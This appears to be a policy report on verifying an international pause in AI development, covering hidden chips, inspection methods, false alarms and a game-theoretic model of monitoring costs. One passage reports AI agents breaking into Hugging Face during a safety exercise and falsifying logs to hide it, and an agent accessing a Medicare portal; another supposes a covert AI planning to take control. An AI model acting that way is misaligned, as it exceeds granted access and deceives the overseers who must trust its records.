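Better algorithms could more than make up for chip failures. Suppose an agreement slowed progress so that the compute needed for a given model fell by only 1.3x a year. A stock that lost 9% of its chips each year would still become about 18% more useful annually (1.3 × 0.91 ≈ 1.18). The failure rate would have to reach 23% a year to cancel the progress. Waiting for hidden chips to wear out therefore works only if research nearly stops as well.

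### Dismantle the industry or audit it

Supporters of dismantling argue that fabs and lithography machines are much easier to police than research because they are few and very large. VerWey cites ASML's statement that a single EUV lithography system travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Once the industry was gone, an open breakout would take years, because a government that expelled the inspectors would have no large stock of chips to seize.

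Auditing the industry, as Plan A proposes, leaves that stock of chips in place. If China had 9% of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, it could in theory repeat the Grok 4 run within a day of breaking the agreement. In practice, the chips' locations and connections would slow the run, but it would still take only days or weeks.

The case for auditing is that it makes hidden chips matter less, because legal developers under Plan A would have hundreds of times as many chips as a covert project. If governments destroyed all but two million declared chips, they would have only four times as many as a covert project with 500,000. If they destroyed all declared chips, the project would have no competitor, and its researchers could spend a decade improving algorithms while no one else made progress. Dismantling therefore protects least against chips that a government hid beforehand, though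 it protects most against an open breakout.

Supporters reply that governments that had destroyed their own fabs would have shown how seriously they took the danger, so a would-be violator would expect them to bomb a hidden project once they found it. They also argue that a covert AI system would have less to work with in a world without large data centres and advanced robots. It might devise a plan for taking control, but someone would first have to build the machines to carry it out, and other countries would probably notice. The first argument is less convincing if leaders fear AI but still want their own to be slightly ahead, because they could sign the agreement sincerely and still cheat.

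The choice depends largely on how many chips could stay hidden. If inspectors could be confident that only a few thousand were hidden, dismantling would be the better option, because it would remove the fast open route and leave little for a covert project to use. If hundreds of thousands were hidden, dismantling without tight restrictions on research could make the covert project the world's leading developer.

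Governments could also keep a smaller chip industry running under audit. Replacing 9% of a declared stock of 20 million H100-equivalents each year would take 1.8 million new ones, less than a tenth of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The declared stock would then stay 40 times as large as a hidden stock of 500,000. But the fabs, spare parts and trained staff would remain in use, so a government that seized them would not need the six to 20 months it takes to reopen a closed fab.

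## Detecting, confirming and answering a violation

Whether governments dismantle the chip industry or audit it, the other parties have to detect a violation, confirm it and respond before the violator finishes. Nobody has tried this for AI, so estimates of how long it would take rest on detailed proposals, nuclear practice and, for discovery and notification, two incidents involving OpenAI's systems in 2026.

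### How soon the alarm would go off

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which anyone with a large cluster of AI chips regularly declares which chips it has and what it did with them, and inspectors check the declarations. A violator could lie about a declared training run, openly run something forbidden and hope nobody notices, use declared chips for undeclared work, or hide a whole cluster. It would pick whichever method the inspectors are least likely to catch, so even excellent monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if hidden ones are easy to run.

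For most methods the parties can choose the speed of detection, at a price. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors could check declarations every few months or every few days, and checking ten times as often costs roughly ten times as much. If the checks are T days apart and each has a probability q of catching a violation in progress, inspectors will catch a violator that starts just after a check in:

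average delay = T / q

If inspectors check every 90 days and each check has a 50% chance of catching a violation, the average delay before detection is 180 days. Weekly checks of the same quality would cut the delay to 14 days but cost about 13 times as much.

The IAEA paces its nuclear inspections in a similar way. Its safeguards glossary sets "timeliness goals" for detecting the diversion of enough material for one weapon: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. But the glossary estimates that this takes only seven to ten days for material already in metal form, so a state could finish the components before the one-month detection goal.

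Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that breakout time affects how often inspectors must check. If a violator needs one to eight weeks to post-train an existing model, a monthly check could easily come too late.

The table lists the main methods. Its readiness entries are based on the two studies, but the times are rough inferences from how each method works, since nobody has measured them.

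| Method | Ready now? | Likely time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips by random inspection | Partly, since older chips are hard to trace | Weeks to months |
| Visits and cameras at declared sites | Yes | The same day if the host bars inspectors, otherwise the next visit |
| Satellite images | Yes, as a supplement | Weeks to months, during construction |
| Power readings | For rough checks only | Days |
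| Devices attached to chips | No | Hours to days after analysis |
| Security features inside chips | Partly, but probably not secure enough | Hours to days |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Yes | Unpredictable |

To track chips, inspectors would follow them from the factory until their owners destroy them. They would visit a random sample of registered chips and check that each is where its owner says it is. A fairly small sample is enough to reveal a large diversion. If 1% of the chips on the register have gone missing, a check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

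1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 0.1% of the registered chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 3,000. But sampling the register cannot reveal chips that were never on it, so this method does little to detect smuggled chips or a stock that a government hid before the agreement began.

Visits to declared data centres are close to established nuclear practice. The IAEA checks the design of a nuclear plant during construction to rule out hidden rooms, and AI inspectors could do the same for data centres. They could also leave cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. An open breakout is easy to detect, because a government's refusal to admit inspectors is itself a warning. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could presume a violation when this happens.

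Satellites can help find undeclared sites, particularly during construction. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 took about four months to build, so an observer would have had time to notice a similar site. But an image doesn't show what the chips inside are computing, and a violator could build underground or disguise the site as something else. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellites as a supplement. They add that each disguise brings its own risk, because it involves more contractors who might talk.

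Power readings can help distinguish training from answering customers' questions, but they can't show on their own whether a training run breaks the rules.

#### Watching the chips themselves

More exact monitoring requires devices attached to the chips or their network cables. Some would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on chips they trust and see whether the results match. They would also check that the declared work accounts for all the computation the sensors measured.

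Small measurement errors matter when a country has millions of chips. If the sensors are accurate to within 2%, a country with five million declared H100-equivalents could hide the work of 100,000 of them, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about five months. Baker and colleagues accept that this kind of monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computation. Agreements can tolerate less of it as training a model of a given capability takes less computation.

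The experts also disagree about when such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused work. They judge that nobody could verify detailed rules on data-centre computation today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues agree that the problems look solvable, but they list spotting code and data designed to fake a declared run among those still unsolved, and the parties might have to produce and install millions of devices. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates ranging from two years to "total impossibility" for hardware-based verification between states. A government negotiating an agreement now could not safely count on having this kind of verification.

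Chips could also monitor themselves. Some already have security features that let them sign a record of what they ran, and a more ambitious design would block forbidden work, so that detection speed would no longer matter. But the chip would then have to resist tampering by its owner. Baker and colleagues are doubtful about current designs and mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Harack and colleagues expect that even if engineers produced a secure design, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

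#### People who know

Detecting a violation through human sources requires no new technology. A frontier project involves many people, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. National intelligence agencies would also look for violations, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them.

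An insider is much more likely to report a violation if the project is large. Suppose each insider has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 92% with 500 insiders and 22% with 50. Real insiders aren't independent, since a government would choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. AI systems that take over research would also reduce the number of people who need to know, although someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

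Human sources matter most for violations with no single large site to find. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a violator that spreads a training run across many small sites, each below the size that owners would have to register. MIRI's draft agreement already prohibited this, but its original definition of a registrable cluster made the rule hard to enforce. MIRI concluded from a simulation that a stricter definition would nearly double the violator's costs and require about five times as many sites. The violator would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That seems plausible for a project of this size, but the simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and MIRI assumes that inspectors have already located nearly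 all the chips.

### When inspection is itself a threat

A state may refuse effective inspections even if it intends to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side, but not so much that it helps that side attack or gain an advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring can do both, so the states keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

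States have a good deal to hide from AI inspectors. An inspector who can read a training run might copy the weights or learn the methods, which would help the inspector's own state reach the dangerous threshold sooner. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets for an attack. Intelligence agencies and armed forces will probably also use the same kinds of chips for work they would never show a rival.

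The technical reply is to let a computer do the inspecting. Harack and colleagues propose a procedure that depends on cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from a file. The code doesn't reveal the file, but its owner can't later substitute a different file without producing a different code. The procedure would work as follows:

1. While a data centre trains a model, trusted hardware produces commitments to the code, the data and the resulting weights.
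2. The owner later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail".

This would answer much of the objection about stolen weights and methods, provided the neutral data centre is secure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that existing technology for such confidential tests probably can't withstand every attack a state could mount. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, would require less trust in hardware, but Baker and colleagues estimate that they multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

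The procedure also can't hide where the declared data centres are. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same risk. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because both countries also had submarines that would probably have escaped a first strike, and a large data centre can't be moved and hidden as a submarine can.

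States might also protect their secrets by making inspectors wait before examining sensitive work, and Harack and colleagues list this delay among the terms to negotiate. Each week of delay shortens the time left to respond to a violation by a week.

### Telling a violation from a false alarm

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. In an invented example, inspectors carry out 10,000 checks, and 10 of them concern a real violation. The test raises an alarm for 90% of violations and for 2% of compliant sites. It therefore catches nine violations, but it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 compliant cases:

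probability that an alarm is real = 9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

No government would impose sanctions or bomb a data centre on a 4% probability of a violation. If inspectors give every flagged site a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability rises to 67% for sites that fail again. It reaches about 99% for sites that also fail a third test. But if each extra test takes two weeks, this adds four weeks, and requiring three failures wrongly clears about three of the original ten violators. The tests may also not be independent, because unusually inefficient software could make an honest company look as if it were hiding computation on every test.

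Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome steps for ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site, then demand more access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could require the owner to switch off its chips during the investigation. A shutdown is particularly useful against breakout because it halts the violator's progress while inspectors investigate. However, it works only at declared sites whose owners comply, and a false alarm would cost an honest company a great deal of money.

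Two incidents in 2026 show how slow discovery and notification can be. Both involved a private company's systems rather than a government's secret project, and neither was a treaty violation. In July, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports, citing Reuters, that the nearly 700 agents were taking part in a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

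The Australian case took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay was spent discovering the access and how much was spent telling the government, but the total is longer than the one to eight weeks that post-training an existing model might take.

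It is hard to say whether treaty inspectors would do better. They would be looking for violations with equipment designed to find them, but they would have less access than OpenAI, which owned the systems involved in the July attack and could examine them without anyone's permission. An inspector who identified the company responsible would also have to find out whether its government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their territory or chips, so that failure to report would be evidence of complicity.

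### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Asking the other side may be the quickest way to clear up a suspected violation. The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which also created a dialogue on risks and benefits and promised another exchange in or by November. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

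Almost seven weeks later the channel was still not ready. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun, and refers to a direct channel that the two countries "are establishing". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel on 12 November as under development.

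Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would still need a domestic system that requires its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

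A covert training project causes no such harm until it succeeds, so it might never meet that threshold. The channel also relies on a government reporting its own problems, which a violator would not do. The channel could still help with false alarms. If American analysts saw something odd at a Chinese data centre, they would have someone to call, and an early explanation might save weeks of investigation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

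### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators worried too much about finding violations. In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961), he argued that the risk of discovery does not deter a government from cheating unless it expects to lose more from the other side's reaction than it would gain. Before signing an agreement, a government should therefore ask both whether it could detect cheating and whether it would be politically and militarily able to react.

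In the 1930s, for example, the British government knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, yet in 1935 it signed a naval agreement that accepted part of the violation. Leaders would also be tempted to tolerate violations of an AI agreement. A leader who announces a violation has to admit that the agreement has failed and then choose among difficult responses, perhaps on the strength of intelligence that can't be made public. Waiting for better evidence is a worse choice when breakout takes weeks, though it will usually look prudent.

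Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, reciprocal violations, and cyber or physical attacks among the possible responses. The times below are rough estimates based on engineering lead times and past disputes, counted from when the government gives the order.

| Response | Time before it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Days to weeks | The violator can stall |
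| Sanctions | Several months to a year or more | The violator may accept the cost |
| Cutting off chips | Years, if the violator already has enough | Existing chips keep running |
| Restarting one's own programme | Weeks to months, or over a year without data centres | Both sides approach the dangerous threshold |
| Sabotage | Days if prepared, otherwise months or years | The violator may recover |
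| Attack | Hours to days if forces are ready, otherwise weeks | Retaliation, and sites nobody has found |

Sanctions are slow because they work by making a government change its mind. Kemp wanted Iran's breakout time to be close to a year partly so that sanctions would have time to take effect. A chip cutoff can be announced quickly, but it doesn't affect a training run already under way, and existing chips wear out slowly. A cutoff helps more against a violator that needs more chips or that depends on foreign parts for its own chip factories.

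How quickly a government could restart its own programme depends on what it kept. A government that still had chips, staff and recent models would face much the same lead times as a violator in an open breakout, but one without data centres would have to build them first. In nuclear arms control, restarting a programme can remove the violator's advantage by restoring the balance. With AI, it might remove that advantage but create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, since two countries would then be racing towards it.

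Sabotage can be fast only if it is prepared long in advance. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, took years to develop. An attack on a declared data centre needs less preparation than one on a covert site, which must first be found.

In an open breakout, most of these responses would arrive too late. Suppose a government takes one day to detect the violation, a week to confirm it and three weeks to decide how to respond. Those 29 days are as long as a Grok 4-sized training run takes on 500,000 chips at 40% utilisation. The government may have a few more weeks while the violator finishes and tests the model. That is enough time for an attack, sabotage prepared in advance or some post-training of its own, but not for sanctions. If the violator only has to post-train an existing model, even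 an attack may come after the model is finished.

A covert project that needs 14 years leaves time for every response in the table if someone finds it early. But the government that finds it may not know when the project began, how many chips it has or how good its methods are. The project could be one year in or twelve, and the government would have to choose between sanctions and a faster response without knowing how much time was left.

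## How the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Even if both sides keep an agreement, each may have less time to respond to a violation in the second year than in the first. If factories keep making chips during a pause in AI development, a country that cheats later can do so with more compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for two rival countries that agree to a three-year pause. In the main example, after 18.9 months the countries are no longer willing to pay for the monitoring that would deter cheating. Gan chose several of the inputs for illustration, so the date is not a forecast, but the equations show which assumptions it depends on.

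### How long a leader can stop

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a

T* is the catch-up time in months. G₀ is the capability gap when the leader stops, a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

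Catching up takes longer than the follower's original lag because the follower has less and less to learn from a leader that has stopped advancing. Suppose the follower is keeping pace 100 points and six months behind, so it advances 16.7 points a month. About 13.3 of those come from diffusion from the leader and 3.4 from the follower's own research. Six months after the leader stops, the follower has closed only 69 points, and its progress has slowed to about 7.5 points a month. It needs another six months to close the remaining 31.

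The 12 months in this example are an input to Gan's model, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan calculated that for a six-month lag to take 12 months to close at constant research speeds, diffusion would have to supply 80% of the follower's progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Nobody has measured this share directly.

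### More chips, less time

The full model follows AI from the "Automated Coder", which can take over machine-learning engineering, to TED-AI, the expert-level milestone that also appears in Plan A. At full speed, the leader gets from one to the other in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so the follower's research capacity doubles every 12 months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives the example that halving research compute slows research to about 71% of its previous pace.

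During a pause, both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that breaks the agreement after a year can do its own research twice as fast as it could on the first day. Doubling *a* in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts the time to 5.1. In the full model, where compute also grows while the follower is catching up, Gan finds a catch-up time of 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

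A fixed inspection standard fails under these conditions. If inspectors take ten months to discover a secret programme, they will be in time if it begins on the first day of the pause but too late if it begins a year later. Comparing the two countries' best models would not give any warning either, because the leader would still appear to be six months ahead.

The leader's chips also accumulate during the pause. In Gan's example, a leader that restarts on schedule at month 36 reaches TED-AI at month 39.6, so development that would have taken 18 months before the pause takes 3.6 months after it. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends.

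Still, the reduction in risk is a strong reason to want a long pause. Gan's scenario assumes that full-speed development by one country carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that risk rises to 80% when two countries race. A mutual pause lowers it to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and 2.3% if it lasts 36, because both countries continue safety research. But these figures assume that the first country to reach TED-AI somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79% with a 24-month pause.

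### What each side would pay for monitoring

To find out whether the two countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily, Gan models it as a game. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control over AI at 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are:

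- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each
- one breaks out successfully: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- the other waits while this happens: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring changes this if it can expose a breakout while there is still time to respond. The response in the game is to restart development, which turns the breakout into a race. The threat is credible because racing pays the other country 1.0 and waiting pays only 0.6. A government that is thinking of cheating therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble. If p is the chance of discovery in time, the two are equally attractive when:

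2.5 = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This gives p ≈ 32%. If discoveries occur at random, at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one during a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). That chance reaches 32% when m × w is about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than a maximum of 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556 discoveries a month. The minimum rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches this maximum when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

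| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Minimum monitoring (discoveries a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The time to respond shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last review date at which both governments would still choose to continue the pause. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both governments would prefer to race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

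A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because a violator gains 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 by failing. A government might still try if it valued control more than its rival supposed, or thought its own secrecy was unusually good, and it would then succeed 68% of the time. Limiting the chance of success to 10% would take a discovery rate of about 0.19 a month over a 12-month window, six times the minimum needed to deter. Both countries would pay for that only if monitoring cost less than 30% of what Gan assumes. At the baseline cost, even the most monitoring they would pay for leaves a breakout on the first day with a 51% chance of success, so the agreement suits governments that trust the deterrence calculation more than they trust inspectors to catch a violator.

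### What moves the date

The monitoring cost matters a great deal, as do the speed of the response and the similarity of the two countries.

| Change to the main example | Last supportable review (month) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
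| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

The game can last until month 31.8 at the latest. After that, even an unanswered breakout could not succeed before the pause ends, so there is no longer one to deter.

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the time the agreement can last by about four months. A government that needs four weeks to confirm a violation and decide what to do therefore loses nearly four months of the agreement before its engineers have started work. A leader that had closed its data centres and needed four months to build new ones could sustain the agreement only until about month 4. If it needed more than five months, the agreement could not start at all. This is a real drawback of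 dismantling, since the more thoroughly a leader gives up its ability to restart, the weaker its threat to do so becomes.

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's baseline, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If an agreement made the follower match the leader, the simulated risk of a 36-month pause would fall by 32%. Applying the same 32% cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The gain disappears if verifying the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than 27%.

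A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving diffusion, which Gan treats as roughly equivalent to better security for algorithms, would lengthen the catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it to 13.3. Gan treats these last two changes as roughly equivalent to hardware restrictions.

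Near equals have much less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and so needs no diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the baseline cost, no agreement can begin unless the follower is at least 11.6 months behind.

If the two countries have equal capabilities, either would be ahead as soon as it started cheating, so the result depends on how large a lead is decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement can start. If the decisive lead is 12 months, the last review is at month 12.4, and if it is the whole 18-month development period, the last review is at month 22.8.

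### Does the example resemble the United States and China?

The 18.9 months matter only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months before restarting, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches TED-AI first. Once in front, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Gan acknowledges that a breakout by the follower would not be decisive in this calibration if reaching TED-AI first is what counts. The follower could plausibly use a temporary lead for a cyberattack or to coerce its rival before either reached the final milestone, but Gan assumes this danger and does not derive it.

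The example may also assume too weak a follower, one whose own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, or roughly a fifth as much. By Gan's square-root rule, China could then do its own research at about 46% of the American pace. In the closest case that Gan calculates, the follower works at 42% of the leader's pace. It catches up in 7.6 months at the start of a pause, and an agreement can be sustained only until month 2.5.

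Comparing single sites gives a result more favourable to the agreement. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. That corresponds to about 26% of the leader's research speed, and the closest of Gan's cases lasts until month 8.0. Unless Chinese developers get much less research out of each chip, either ratio makes the main example look optimistic and means the AI Futures Project's guess of a year is too long. They may get much less, since Huawei's chips are harder to use for training.

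On the other hand, Gan probably overstates how fast a Chinese programme would grow. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute did grow that fast in 2024 and 2025, from about 103,000 to 386,000 and then 1.7 million H100-equivalents. But the world's total stock of compute only tripled in 2025, and the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Refitting Gan's equations to 3x annual growth moves the last review to about month 23, and 2.5x moves it to about month 27.

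Growth in China could be slower still. Tao cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that China's AI capacity will rise from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028, or about 1.4x a year. (An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.) At that rate, a 12-month window would still be about ten months long after two years, and it would not shrink to zero during a three-year pause. The projection may be too low. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, implies a national stock of about two million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone would add more than 40% to that.

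#### A whole national programme in secret

In Gan's equations, the secret programme is the follower's entire normal research effort, which grows with the country's whole stock of chips. That describes an open breakout better than a covert project. If inspectors watched the declared chips well enough to limit a covert project to a thirtieth of the follower's usual compute, and its chip stock didn't grow, its own research would run about 5.5 times slower. The same equations would then give a catch-up time of nearly two and a half years. That estimate still assumes the project can absorb the leader's methods as fast as a national industry can, though in practice it would need chips to try them out.

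New production therefore matters for a covert project on hidden chips only if some of it escapes the inspectors. In an open breakout all of it matters, but the random delay before discovery, which is central to the monitoring game, mostly disappears, and the time is spent deciding and responding.

#### Payoffs and threats

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 lengthens the critical window to 8.9 months and moves the last review to about month 11. The monitoring cost is equally uncertain and covers only resources. It would also have to include the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

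Gan also assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and keeps this window fixed throughout the main example even though the leader's chips accumulate too. If the window shrinks as the leader's compute grows and a 12-month advance is decisive, the follower runs out of time first and the last review is at month 12.4. If the leader must reach TED-AI to win, the last review stays at month 18.9.

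The result is more troubling when Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those from the takeoff scenario, in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breakout would then rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so the agreement holds for only about four months. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% risk, the threat works from the start, but cooperation gains so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Governments that are very afraid of AI would need another threat, such as sanctions or an attack, which Gan doesn't model.

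The game also covers only one round of decisions. Repeated reviews might help, because a government that expects to benefit from future cooperation has more to lose by cheating. The game has no false alarms, whereas real inspectors would have to spend part of the window ruling them out. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, both countries might still race, since neither gains by pausing alone.

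### If chip production stops as well

Governments could keep the catch-up time from shrinking by freezing the stock of chips. If compute stops growing at the start of the pause, Gan's equations give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. This is longer than the original 12 months because the follower also gets no new chips while it is catching up. A freeze that begins at month 12 holds the time at about ten months. One that begins at month 24 holds it at about 6.6 months, slightly below the critical window and so too late to save the agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

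The freeze requires inspectors to verify that no hidden factories are making chips, and customers get no additional computing capacity while it lasts.

During a freeze on chips, researchers can still find ways to get more from the chips they have. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, human researchers could keep making models more efficient to run. Companies might also generate training data before the pause and save it. A contributor to *Is pausing AI possible*, a 2024 forum discussion, guesses that a strict compute limit would slow AI development only two- to fourfold.

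Gan's game includes no such progress during a compliant pause. A rough way to add it is to treat better algorithms as extra compute. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year while the stock of chips grows 4x, effective compute grows 12x. Refitting the equations on this basis, with the payoffs and monitoring cost unchanged, gives:

| Annual growth in chips | Annual gain from algorithms | Last supportable review |
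|---|---|---|
| 4x | none | month 18.9 |
| 4x | 3x | about month 12 |
| none | 3x | about month 23 |
| none | 10x | between months 12 and 13 |
| none | 1.3x | the pause ends first |

If algorithms improve 3x a year, freezing chip production nearly doubles how long the agreement lasts, but it still doesn't last the full three years. At 10x a year, the agreement ends sooner than in Gan's main example, even though nobody is making chips. The follower's catch-up time stays long enough only if the governments also slow research so that algorithms improve about 1.3x a year.

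The conversion is crude because better algorithms would also make both countries' existing models more capable, and the leader might benefit more than the follower. But a follower that kept its discoveries secret would gain time without moving any chips, and inspectors counting hardware would not detect it.

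## When lead time favours a settlement and when it favours an attack

In Gan's game, a government that discovers a breakout can only wait or join the race. A real government could also launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. More time before the breakout succeeds can make a settlement easier to reach, but under some conditions it makes an early attack look better. The evidence comes mostly from formal models that political scientists built to explain wars and nuclear disputes.

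### Why a rising state's promise fails

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by dividing it in advance according to their chances of winning. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why they may fail to. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, so they may disagree about who would win. Even if they agree, they may face a commitment problem, meaning that they have no way to bind themselves to a bargain.

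A state that is about to become stronger would like to promise not to exploit its new position. But both sides know the promise would be "worthless once the rising state achieves a dominant position", in the words of Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. The other state may therefore attack while it still can.

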